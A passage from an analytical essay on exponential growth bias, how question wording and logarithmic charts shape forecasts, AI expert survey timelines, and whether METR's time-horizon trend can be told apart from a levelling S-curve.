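The experiment also tested Jones's idea that people fit the simplest polynomial to the points they see. More points require a higher-order polynomial, which climbs faster, so showing people more points should have raised their answers. The results matched this prediction for three points but not for five or seven. Jones later argued that people fit a quadratic curve however many points they see. A quadratic puts the price of Keren's object at $55.40, which is closer to the median answer of $20.70 than the exponential is. It fits the Israelis' answers less well because they guessed higher, though Jones had expected that of people with experience of high inflation.

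Wagenaar and Timmers suggested instead that people judge growth from the first few differences between neighbouring figures, which get smaller when more figures cover the same stretch. In the fitted formula, β stayed near zero however many figures students saw, so they did not become more sensitive to the rate of growth. Seeing a few widely spaced figures only made them more willing to name large numbers, by giving them a general feeling that "it is going to be a large number".

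Wagenaar and Timmers found the same effect when they showed growth as duckweed spreading over a pond instead of as numbers. People underestimated how fast the weed would spread, and seeing more stages of its growth made their estimates worse.

If this carries over to technology, someone who follows every small release may expect less future progress than someone who checks every five years and sees a large jump. Kurzweil suspected something similar of scientists who are close to their work. But the experiments lasted only minutes and used tidy series, and people who follow a field for years also learn other things about it.

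### Warnings and smaller steps

For a long time, attempts to correct this error had mixed results. Levy and Tasoff, for instance, showed some participants a graph of $100 growing at the relevant rate, and it made no difference. The coronavirus then gave researchers a case of fast growth that people cared about.

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of Americans from the second half of March 2020. In the first, participants tried to recall the number of cases on each of the past five days. On average, their figures were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%. They remembered the growth as close to a straight line, even though they had just lived through it. Conservatives underestimated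 the growth more than liberals did.

In the second study, half of the participants first read a three-sentence warning that many people wrongly think of cases as rising at a steady pace, when the number was doubling every three days. These participants remembered a more strongly curved rise and supported social distancing more, but the warning removed only part of the bias.

In the third study, participants learned the current number of cases and that it doubled every three days, then estimated the number 15 days later. Half of them worked in five steps, with an estimate for every third day. Their final estimates were 2.73 times as high as those of people who estimated only the final number. Both groups had the same information, so the difference came from working through it one doubling at a time.

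Sebastian Jäckle and Felix Ettensperger repeated the third study with 124 political science students in Freiburg that November (*Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, 2021). The students had recently done mathematics at school and had heard about exponential growth in the news for months. Jäckle and Ettensperger told them all that the United States had 25,000 confirmed infections on 22 March and 50,000 on 25 March, and asked for the number on 9 April. They also told half the students that the easiest method was to double the number every three days, and gave them room to write down the steps. This half gave estimates 142% higher on average than the other half. The students in this half were also more in favour of limits on social contact, but their views on masks and closing restaurants hardly differed from the others'.

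Jäckle and Ettensperger estimated that 10 to 15% of the American participants in the earlier study had not read the questions properly or had clicked at random. Careless answers to a question like this tend to be much too high, which raises the average. The students' answers did not show this pattern, so it is reassuring that the two studies agree.

Still, the experiments show only that people can carry out a doubling when told to. The answer scored as correct for the students was 1.6 million, from five doublings of 50,000, but the United States recorded fewer than half a million cases by 9 April because the spread slowed. Students who answered too low may have miscalculated or may have expected the doubling to stop, and either would count as bias in the experiment.

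People won't look for help in judging exponential growth unless they know they need it. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021) describes people as overconfident in their poor judgements of growth. Levy and Tasoff measured this overconfidence in the laboratory, where errors cost subjects an average of $13.94 per question, but subjects would pay only $5.76 for the correct answer.

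*Misperception of Exponential Growth* (Cordes, Foltice and Langer, 2019) examined what people think is difficult about exponential growth. Business students answered 14 questions about household finance, first without a calculator and then with one. The easiest asked for the future value of an investment, and the hardest involved savings plans with yearly payments. After each question in the first round, the students said how likely their answer was to be within 10% of the right one and how much they would pay to use a calculator.

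The students greatly overestimated their accuracy, yet they also offered more for the calculator than it was worth to them, sometimes far more. Their offers had little to do with how much it helped. They wanted it when they felt unsure, but on the hardest questions they often didn't know what to calculate. Cordes and colleagues separate arithmetical errors, which a calculator can fix, from conceptual ones, which it can't. People who underestimate the growth of a technology may likewise think their method is right and their numbers are only a little off.

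### Does the bias affect forecasts of AI?

None of this shows that exponential growth bias affects the dates people give for advances in AI. Meikle set out to test that in several other studies for his dissertation, and he knew of no earlier research on the bias in judgements of technological progress. All his participants were Americans who answered online for 10 to 30 cents.

In September 2017 he asked 213 people when computers would be able to do various things, including four that computers had already done. The median answer for those four was 2020 for winning an image-matching contest, beating a professional at poker and checking legal documents for errors, and 2030 for identifying types of cancer. Between 5% and 15% of people, depending on the task, said that computers would never do it.

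Meikle took this as support for his hypothesis that people underestimate AI because they underestimate exponential growth. But these people may not have heard about the poker victory, which was only months old. Someone who hadn't heard about it would put it in the future whether she expected linear or exponential progress.

In his second study, members of the public gave earlier dates for AI milestones than experts had given in previous surveys, although he had expected them to give later ones. Each of the 388 participants answered a question about one of two milestones. Some gave the years by which AI able to do most jobs as well as a typical human would exist with a probability of 10%, 50% and 90%. Their median year for a 50% chance was 2040, compared with 2045 for the experts, and for a 90% chance it was 2055, compared with 2075. The other participants judged when a computer could pass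 for a human in an hour of typed conversation. They gave 2030 for a 50% chance, while the experts had given 2040.

The comparison is not quite fair, because the two groups of experts answered in 2009 and around 2013, before some of the progress that the public had seen. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that ordinary people give late dates because they can't imagine exponential growth. The same kind of participants enormously underestimated compound interest. They probably did not work out their dates for AI from a growth rate.

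Two further studies included growth rates. In one, 802 people estimated the gap in intelligence between computers and either humans or chimpanzees, and how fast computers were improving. Meikle then calculated what their estimates implied for 50 years later and asked whether they agreed. On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement was 4.29 for the comparison with humans and 4.54 for the comparison with chimpanzees. People thus agreed only weakly with the consequences of their own estimates. The slightly lower agreement for humans suggests that they also resisted a conclusion they disliked, though the difference is small.

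In the other study, 909 people read that computers would take over, or help with, a growing number of jobs. The number rose by a fixed 50,000 a year, by 10% a year or by 50% a year. They then rated how far they agreed that computers would do this in essentially all jobs by a certain year. Agreement averaged 3.99 for the fixed rise and 3.63 for the 50% rise. Meikle had predicted this difference from exponential growth bias. But the year in the question was 4516 for the fixed rise and 2055 for the 50% rise, and people may well find any sweeping change more believable in 2,500 years than within their lifetimes. On the figures they had read, growth of 50% a year would have covered all 125 million American jobs by about 2038, some 17 years before the date in the question.

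Meikle asked 100 people when self-driving cars would cover 90% of the miles driven in the United States, and their median answer was 2055. The AI researcher Stuart Russell, who called himself more pessimistic than most experts, told him 2025 or 2030. Meikle offered this as a sign that the public would be surprised by how soon the cars came, but 2025 has passed without self-driving cars reaching the 90% share.

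The experiments on savings and epidemics therefore give good evidence that people underestimate exponential growth, but the evidence that this makes them expect AI too late is weak, and some of it points the other way. Meikle measured errors about interest in one group of people and predicted dates for AI in another, so his results can't show whether the people who underestimate growth the most also give the latest dates, as Kurzweil's explanation predicts.

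## Does the wording of a question or the drawing of a chart change how near a trend looks?

Meikle's participants hugely underestimated compound interest, but similar people gave early dates for AI. This may be partly because people in the interest task knew the date and had to estimate the amount, while someone forecasting the singularity starts from a threshold and estimates the date. Psychologists have compared the two kinds of task and found that people usually do better when they estimate the date.

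### Asking when instead of how much

Timmers and Wagenaar wanted to present exponential growth so that ordinary people could follow it. They noticed that one can often restate a rising series as a falling one. A newspaper can report how many litres of petrol a dollar buys instead of rising prices, or the land available per person instead of a growing population. Someone could likewise describe progress in computing by the falling cost of a calculation.

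A falling series is easier to continue because its first figures cover most of the total change. A series that drops from 22,026 to 403 in four years can fall only about 400 further, while one that rises from 3 to 148 still has to rise by almost 22,000 over the next five years. Timmers and Wagenaar compare this with a finding by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. People estimated the product of the numbers from 1 to 8 much better when the sequence began 8 × 7 × 6 than when it began 1 × 2 × 3.

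Students who had to estimate when a falling series would reach a given value also did better than students who had to predict its value. Timmers and Wagenaar fitted the 1975 formula to the predicted values and used it to calculate the dates the other group would be expected to give. In 61 of 63 comparisons, the students' dates were earlier than the calculated ones, and so more accurate. For a moderately steep series, the formula implied that students at the third quartile would be about seven or eight years late, but they were at most two years late.

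Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, compared the two forms for a rising quantity. In late March 2020, during the first wave of the coronavirus, they questioned 459 students at Swiss universities about an imaginary outbreak that started with 974 cases. Each student was told either the daily growth rate or the doubling time, and estimated either the number of cases after 30 days or how long the outbreak would take to reach a million, which made four groups. The results already given from *Intuition and exponential growth* come from the group that was told the daily rate and estimated cases.

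Every student judged both fast growth (26% a day, doubling every three days) and slow growth (9% a day, doubling every eight days). The table shows the true answers in brackets. A student who named too few cases or too many days underestimated growth.

| What students knew and estimated | Median, fast growth | Share who underestimated it | Median, slow growth | Share who underestimated it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
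| Daily rate; cases after 30 days | 15,000 (999,253) | 90% | 5,000 (12,923) | 65% |
| Doubling time; cases after 30 days | 256,000 (997,376) | 67% | 15,000 (13,105) | 41% |
| Daily rate; days until a million | 30 (30) | 42% | 90 (80) | 54% |
| Doubling time; days until a million | 30 (30) | 21% | 80 (80) | 28% |

Students who knew the daily rate thus expected 15,000 cases after 30 days when asked for the number of cases, but a million after 30 days when asked how long it would take to reach a million. The two answers can't come from the same mental picture of the curve. An outbreak that grows exponentially from 974 cases to 15,000 in 30 days would take about 76 days to reach a million, and one that grows in a straight line would take nearly six years.

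Some of this accuracy may be luck. Thirty days is a month and 90 days is three months, so people who knew the daily rate may have guessed in round calendar units. The advantage of estimating the time is also much smaller for slow growth, where 54% of students gave a time that was too late and 65% gave too few cases. But when about half of people are too late, their errors go in both directions, which is different from the strong bias of 90% erring on the same side.

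Doubling times helped with both kinds of estimate. Going from 974 to a million takes almost exactly ten doublings, so a student who knows that cases double every eight days only has to multiply eight by ten. The median answer of exactly 80 days suggests that many did this. *Intuition and exponential growth* recommends the rule of 72 for people who know only the growth rate. Dividing 72 by the rate in per cent gives the approximate doubling time, so cases that grow by 9% a day double about every eight days.

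Students also estimated the benefit of slowing the outbreak from the fast rate to the slow one. Those who knew the daily rates and estimated cases thought this would prevent 8,600 infections, when the true number was 986,330. Among those who estimated the time gained, students who knew the rates said 60 days, and students who knew the doubling times said 50, which was correct. So people can judge fairly well how a change in the doubling time moves a date, even when they badly misjudge its effect on an amount.

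### Knowing about the bias

Schonger and Sele also tested whether the students knew that people underestimate exponential growth. At the end, they showed each student the fast-growth question again and asked how most of the others had answered it. Among students who had estimated cases, 83% of those who knew the growth rate thought the others had answered too low, but 90% of this group had answered too low themselves. Among those who knew the doubling time, the figures were 91% and 67%.

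*Intuition and exponential growth* compares the students to people who recognise an optical illusion but still see it. A person who wants the right answer has to override her intuition and calculate. The students gave their opinion of the others only after answering, and the question itself may have made them suspicious, so the experiment doesn't show that they had the bias in mind while they were estimating. Still, reading Kurzweil's argument is probably not enough to stop anyone from thinking in straight lines.

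The students who had estimated the time made a different mistake about their fellow students, expecting a bias that most did not show. Two-thirds thought most of the others had overestimated the time, but only 42% had done so in the group that knew the growth rate, and 21% in the group that knew the doubling time. Kurzweil may be making the same mistake when he takes a late forecast as a sign that the forecaster is thinking in straight lines.

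### When nobody supplies the growth rate

People try to predict when the singularity will happen, so exponential growth bias may distort their forecasts less than is often claimed. But the Swiss students had the starting value, the growth rate and the threshold, and they had no reason to doubt that the growth would continue. Someone following the news about AI has to estimate all of these, and the predicted date is especially sensitive to the growth rate.

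Timmers and Wagenaar did not tell their students the growth rate, but the students still managed well with falling numbers. Students did worse with graphs. In a second experiment, 27 students each looked at 72 graphs with two unfinished curves, one heading for the top edge and one for the bottom. One curve started slowly and sped up, while the other started fast and slowed down. The students had to say which would reach its edge first. The two always arrived together, but students chose the slowing curve in 67% of the judgements.

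Anyone who continues both curves in a straight line will make this mistake, because the line reaches a given level later than the accelerating curve and earlier than the slowing one. The effect was large for strongly bent curves and absent for gentle ones. So people can still show the bias when they estimate when something will happen, if they have to judge the growth by eye. None of these experiments covers the case most like an AI forecast, in which people see a rising series of numbers, don't know the rate and have to name a date.

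People may also answer a question about a date by estimating an amount. Someone who wonders when AI will be able to run a laboratory might picture the AI of 2035 and decide whether it would be good enough. She is likely to underestimate how capable that AI will be, and if the AI she pictures falls short, she will choose a later date.

### How wording moves experts

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks about timing in two ways. It gives some researchers a probability, such as 50%, and asks how many years it will take for an event to become that likely. It gives others a number of years and asks how likely the event is to happen within that time. In 2016, the second form produced later forecasts. Researchers asked for a number of years typically gave machines an even chance of reaching human level within 40 years, but those asked about a 40-year period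 typically put the chance at 30%.

This resembles the Swiss result, since people given a fixed date again seem to expect less by then. But the cause may be different, because a researcher who has no idea when something will happen may give a low probability for any year she sees. Unlike the outbreak, the arrival of human-level AI has no known true date, so we can't tell from the survey which form of the question gives the better forecast.

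The published date is an aggregate of many researchers' answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts then use their judgement to decide how to fit a continuous curve to each person's three points and how to combine the curves.

The description of the event makes a bigger difference. The surveys ask about two events. "High-level machine intelligence", often called human-level machine intelligence, means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. "Full automation of labour" means that every occupation can be automated. The latest survey dates from December 2024, though AI Impacts published it only in September 2026. It gives an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042 and of full automation by 2098, according to the Hungarian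 news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| Year of survey | Even chance that machines do every task better | Even chance that every occupation is automatable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The later dates for full automation are hard to justify. An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. The question is about what machines could do, so the decades that employers might reasonably take to replace their staff don't explain the later dates. According to Portfolio, the survey's researchers don't know why the gap is so large, though they think the different definitions and ways of asking explain part of it. People may think about the machine when asked about "every task", but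 about the job hardest to replace when asked about "every occupation".

The gap is also large compared with the change in forecasts over time. Between 2016 and 2024, while AI improved enormously, the forecast date for human-level machine intelligence moved 19 years, from 2061 to 2042. Changing the description in 2024 moved the date 56 years, from 2042 to 2098. A journalist could therefore cite the same survey to say that experts think the event is near or that they think it is far off.

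In practice, people mostly quote the earlier date. *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), a summary from AI Impacts, says its headline date is biased because it leaves out the answers about full automation. It also says the dates assume that science will continue without major disruption, a condition people can easily leave out when they repeat the number. For 2023, *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives the date for full automation, based on 774 responses.

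The description of a milestone can also change when others report it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, attributes the 69-year gap of 2023 to wording. But it describes human-level machine intelligence as the ability to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, which is a much lower threshold than doing every task better and more cheaply than people. A reader relying on the review would think that experts expected the easier achievement in 2047, when they had given that date for the harder one.

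The 2024 survey has its own limits. About 10% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. All had published at one of six leading venues in 2023. People at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because these companies publish less at such venues than they used to. The answers also predate the events of 2025 and 2026.

### The bend that moves with the axis

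On ordinary axes, an exponential curve looks flat for a long time, then bends and shoots up. Someone who sees the present at the bend will feel that dramatic change is near. Robinson, Howard and VanderPlas (2024) write in *Perception and Cognitive Implications of Logarithmic Scales for Exponentially Increasing Data* that exponential growth looks slow at first, then roughly quadratic, and only later obviously exponential.

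But the curve has no special point at which it turns upwards. Multiplying an exponential by a constant k gives the same result as shifting it in time:

k · a · 2^(t/d) = a · 2^((t + d · log2(k))/d).

If a quantity doubles every year, multiplying every value by 1,000 shifts the whole curve about ten years to the left. Extending the vertical axis to 1,000 times its original maximum instead moves the apparent bend about ten years to the right, even though the growth hasn't changed.

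The bend in an exponential curve also moves when someone updates the chart. If the vertical axis is linear and runs from zero to the latest value, the curve's height u years before the end is 2^(−u/d) of its full height, where d is the doubling time in years. With yearly doubling, the curve is at half its full height one year before the end and at about 3% five years before, whatever the starting value and whether the chart ends in 1990 or 2026.

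One can date the bend by defining it as the point where the line climbs at 45 degrees on a square chart. That point is always d · log2(0.693 · T/d) years before the right-hand edge, where d is the doubling time in years and T is the number of years the chart covers. The table applies this formula to a quantity that doubles every year from 2000.

| Years on the chart | Where the bend appears |
|---|---|
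| 2000 to 2010 | early 2007 |
| 2000 to 2020 | early 2016 |
| 2000 to 2030 | second half of 2025 |

Someone looking at the first chart would say growth took off in 2007. On the third chart, the line in early 2007 is at about one seven-millionth of the full height, so nobody could tell it from zero.

In his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", although it is one smooth curve. He is right about the geometry, because a quantity that doubles every year will be 32 times as large in five years and was a thirty-second of its present size five years ago, whichever year you start from. But since the curve looks the same from every year, it gives no reason to think that 2025 was special, and someone could have said the same about computers in 1985. The curve fits his point that people will experience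 the change as gradual, but not his claim that "the takeoff has started", because an exponential has no moment when it takes off.

Something special can still happen on an exponential curve. Redrawing a chart can't change when, if ever, AI becomes able to do all the work of AI researchers, and stretching the vertical axis can't change the date at which a hyperbolic formula reaches infinity. It matters where the threshold lies, and the shape of the line on the page doesn't show that.

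Looking for a bend can also make people notice exponential growth too late. *Intuition and exponential growth* lists the belief that exponential growth is always fast as a common misconception. Early in an epidemic, new cases are few and rise slowly, so people who hold this belief may not recognise the growth as exponential until it is large.

### Logarithmic axes

A logarithmic axis, on which each step multiplies the quantity by the same factor, turns an exponential curve into a straight line. Taking logarithms of the exponential formula gives log2(x) = log2(a) + t/d, which has a slope of 1/d. Someone who extends this line with a ruler is projecting exponential growth, so the habit that misleads people on an ordinary chart gives the right answer here as long as that growth continues.

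A goal can also look nearer on a logarithmic chart than on an ordinary one. Suppose a quantity has to grow from 1 to about a million, which takes 20 doublings, and has completed ten of them. On an ordinary chart it has covered about a thousandth of the distance and seems hardly to have started, while on a logarithmic chart it is halfway there. If the doublings continue at the same pace, half the time has passed, so the logarithmic chart gives a better idea of when the quantity will reach a million.

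People find logarithmic axes hard to read, however. Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, showed 95 Lithuanian students a chart of invented coronavirus cases in Spain, Finland and the Czech Republic. About half studied foreign languages and the rest computer science. Some saw the data on an ordinary vertical axis and others on a logarithmic one.

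The first three questions were about what the chart showed. On one day, the line for Spain stood halfway between the marks for 100 and 1,000 on the logarithmic axis, which means roughly 300 cases. Of the students with this axis, 42% chose 300 and many chose 500, while 86% of those with the ordinary axis chose 300. Students also had to say which of two periods had the larger rise in cases. The correct answer was given by 95% of students with the ordinary axis and 42% of those with the logarithmic axis. Another 52% of the logarithmic group thought the two increases were the same because the line had climbed the same distance on the page.

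Students did better with the logarithmic axis when they had to say whether Czech cases were more likely to grow as they had in Spain or in Finland. The Czech outbreak was following Spain's path with a delay, but on the ordinary chart it still looked small, like Finland's. With the logarithmic axis, 96% of students chose Spain, compared with 60% of those with the ordinary axis. With only two possible answers, 60% is little better than guessing.

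This was a question about recognising a trend, which is easier than putting a number on it. When students had to estimate the number of Czech cases on the tenth day, their answers were inaccurate with either axis. The right answer was 640. With the ordinary axis, the language students gave 282 on average and the computer scientists 414. Students with the logarithmic axis guessed too high.

If forecasters of AI make the same errors, an ordinary chart could lead them to underestimate next year's value and expect the threshold too late, while a logarithmic chart could lead them to overestimate it and expect the threshold too early. But the students saw perfectly smooth, invented data. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues report that Ciccione and colleagues found people overestimated on logarithmic axes when the data had no noise. Real records of technology are noisy, so the overestimates may be smaller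 there.

Earlier studies had disagreed about which axis is better. Ciccione and colleagues found that a logarithmic axis reduced people's underestimates of future growth. Alessandro Romano and colleagues had found in 2020 that it made people worse at describing a chart of exponential growth and at predicting how the growth would continue. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues think their own results explain part of the conflict, because the ordinary axis is better for reading values and the logarithmic one for making predictions. But this doesn't account for the poor predictions in Romano's study. A logarithmic axis seems to help people see that two trends are alike, but it is less clear that it helps them predict a future value.

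Robinson and colleagues tested the more basic ability to see that two exponential curves differ at all. They showed participants sets of 20 small charts and asked them to pick the one that looked most different. Whether a linear or a logarithmic axis helped more depended on how strongly the curves bent, and the advantages were slight. The paper also cites a 2018 survey in which Duncan Menge and colleagues found misunderstandings of logarithmic charts even among professional ecologists. When both axes are logarithmic, as in Kurzweil's *Countdown to Singularity*, people tend to read a straight line as linear growth.

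Brief teaching can help people read these charts. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues showed their students two slides about the kind of chart they had seen, added more labels to its axis and repeated the questions. Before the teaching, the computer scientists had been more confident than the language students but no more accurate. Afterwards, with the logarithmic axis, the share who read the Spanish figure correctly rose from 35% to 89% among the computer scientists, but only from 50% to 58% among the language students. With the ordinary axis, the share who recognised that Czech cases would follow Spain's rose from 61% to 93%. Some of the improvement may have come from the new labels or from thinking about the same questions a second time.

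### Numbers instead of a picture

A plain list of figures may help people predict exponential growth better than a chart does. *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures* (Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar, 2020) tested this in March 2020 on 334 people from 43 countries. Participants saw the real number of coronavirus cases in an unnamed country for three successive weeks, either as figures or as a graph, and predicted the numbers for the next two weeks. They earned a bonus for answers within 5% of the true number.

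The typical answer was much too low. For the later phase of the outbreaks, the median prediction was 9,500 cases for the first week, compared with a true average of 17,450, and 18,000 for the second, compared with 55,934. Banerjee and colleagues measured the error on a logarithmic scale and found that the median person missed 42% of the growth in the first week. Someone with that error would expect about three doublings when cases actually doubled five times. People did expect some acceleration, but their predictions were closer to a straight line than to the true curve.

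People who saw the numbers made smaller errors than those who saw the graph, as in the experiments of the 1970s. This result is more convincing than the earlier ones in that the data were real and people had a reason to try hard. But the people given numbers saw only three, and Wagenaar and Timmers found that showing people a longer list can make their predictions worse.

Banerjee and colleagues also found that people in countries with more than 1,000 cases underestimated growth more than people in countries with fewer than 100. This is surprising because the Israelis in Keren's study had learned something from living with high inflation. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that people in the worst-hit countries may have hoped, or heard from officials, that the outbreak would end soon. If so, they may have understood exponential growth as well as the others but expected it to stop sooner.

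## Can the evidence tell an exponential from a curve about to flatten?

Nothing can keep doubling forever, so people who expect exponential growth to stop are right in the long run. The disagreement is over when it will stop. An S-curve and an exponential nearly coincide for most of the rise, so both can fit the same record about equally well and still lead to very different forecasts.

### Why the early figures look alike

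A logistic curve f with ceiling K has a relative growth rate of r(1 − f/K), where r is its relative growth rate far below the ceiling. An exponential keeps growing at r. At a tenth of its ceiling, the logistic curve's relative growth rate is therefore only 10% lower than the exponential's. If both curves started from the same small value, the logistic curve is also only about 10% below the exponential at that point.

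The table shows how late the difference becomes visible. The turning point is where the curve stops getting steeper, at half the ceiling. The last column gives the time left, measured in doubling times of the early phase.

| Height as a share of the ceiling | Growth rate compared with the exponential | Doubling times left until the turning point |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 6.6 |
| 10% | 90% | 3.2 |
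| 25% | 75% | 1.6 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

Suppose something starts at 1 and at first doubles every year. After seven years, an exponential reaches 128, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000 reaches about 114, and one with a ceiling of a million reaches about 128. If the measurements can be off by 20%, nobody can tell which of the three curves it is following. Telling them apart requires very precise data, a long wait, or some knowledge of what sets the ceiling, such as the amount of food in a dish of bacteria.

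### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known case in AI is a chart by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It uses a measure called the time horizon, which Thomas Kwa and colleagues introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The best systems of early 2025, such as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of around 50 minutes.

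METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For tasks without a reliable time, it mostly relies on an expert's estimate. Each AI system then tries every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

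p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the system's chance of success on a task that takes people time t, h is its horizon (the task length at which p is one half), and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a system with a one-hour horizon has an 80% chance of success on a 15-minute task and a 20% chance on a four-hour task. This curve is also logistic, but it describes how success falls with task length rather than growth over time.

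The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time the tasks take people. AI systems are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and sometimes completed the rest.

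METR then plots the logarithm of each horizon against the system's release date. The points lie close to a straight line, which means the horizon has grown exponentially. METR revised the chart in January, increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and gave several doubling times (METR, 2026). The last column of the table shows how long the horizon would take to grow from 5 hours 20 minutes, the longest in that revision, to a working month of 167 hours.

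| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Time until a working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 2.7 years |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 1.8 years |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 1.2 years |

The doubling time is shorter for later periods, which fits both hyperbolic growth and a single switch from a slower exponential to a faster one. Part of the shortening comes from the choice of tasks. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with the old tasks and 131 with the new ones. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line steeper.

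The estimated doubling time of 131 days has a margin of error that runs from 107 to 161 days. If growth were logistic and started at that pace, the doubling time would be about 146 days by the time the curve reached a tenth of its ceiling. That is within the margin of error, so a slowdown of that size could easily go unnoticed.

METR compared an exponential with a straight line and a hyperbola for the models released up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. METR rejects a logistic curve because it has seen no sign of slowing, and because small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings when only the left side of an S-curve is fitted. The second reason is stronger. The lack of slowing rules out a ceiling close to today's level, but a logistic curve with a distant ceiling would also show no slowing yet.

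### Running out of tasks

To estimate a horizon, METR needs tasks that the system fails. In 2025, the best systems had horizons of one to four hours, a range that contained only 14 tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that these tasks' topics were public, so a company could raise its score by training on similar work, perhaps without meaning to. The January revision raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of them.

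In February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. This was twice that of the previous leader, released two months earlier, but the margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that nobody could tell whether progress had sped up or the jump was a statistical artefact. METR (2026) had also just corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A logistic curve at a tenth of its ceiling is only 10% below the matching exponential, a gap half the size of the largest of these reductions.

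The last point on this version of the chart dates from 8 May 2026. METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a range of 8.5 to 55 hours. The Decoder reported that only five of the 228 tasks were that long. METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and listed newer systems such as GPT-5.5 without a horizon estimate.

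METR resumed the chart on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), having added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially but AI systems are weaker at tasks requiring judgement. For example, when METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

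Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon, the length of task AI can finish, doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The horizon rose from 5 hours and 20 minutes to 40 hours within a year. That is almost three doublings, which averaged about 126 days or less each. This fits the trend since 2023, though METR measured the two horizons on different sets of tasks.

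### Are equal multiples equal steps?

On METR's chart, every tenfold rise in the horizon covers the same distance. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tests whether such rises are also equally hard to achieve. METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time people need. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, letting this line bend but never slope downwards.

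The line was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that tasks that take people half an hour were barely harder for AI than tasks that take them two minutes. A system therefore needed much less improvement to get from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold rises. When Nguyen and Fithian left out some groups of tasks and predicted the results on them, the bent line did better than a straight one on all 12 measures. Most of the gain in accuracy came from systems from the time of GPT-4, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

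Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. They estimated each system's ability without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, the estimates matched METR's horizons almost perfectly. So the flat stretch has had little effect on the chart as a whole so far.

The relationship between a task's length and its difficulty could matter more from now on, because nobody knows how difficulty rises for tasks that take weeks or months. If it rises steeply somewhere in that range, horizons will level off even though AI systems keep improving as steadily as before. If it hardly rises, horizons will grow very quickly without any unusual progress. A bend in the chart could therefore come from a change in the pace of AI progress or in how quickly tasks get harder as they get longer.

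The level of the curve also depends on the success rate required. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected in May that 50% is a low bar and that the chart covers only software. At 80%, the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview falls from 16 hours to 4, a difference of two doublings, or about nine months at 131 days per doubling. METR finds that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar, so someone who requires 80% should expect models to reach a given horizon later, but should not expect the curve to flatten sooner.

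The writer Naam makes a more serious objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, based on figures from inside AI companies in 2026. AI systems succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of around nine minutes at Google and, after Naam's adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's chart were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. A constant gap of 33 times would put OpenAI's figure only five doublings, or less than two years, behind the chart. But Naam finds the gap is widening, because the task length at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than the chart's trend would predict.

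If he is right, AI may be improving exponentially on well-defined tasks but more slowly in everyday research. Four months is a short record, however, and researchers may give the systems harder work as they come to trust them more.

### An S-curve through the same points

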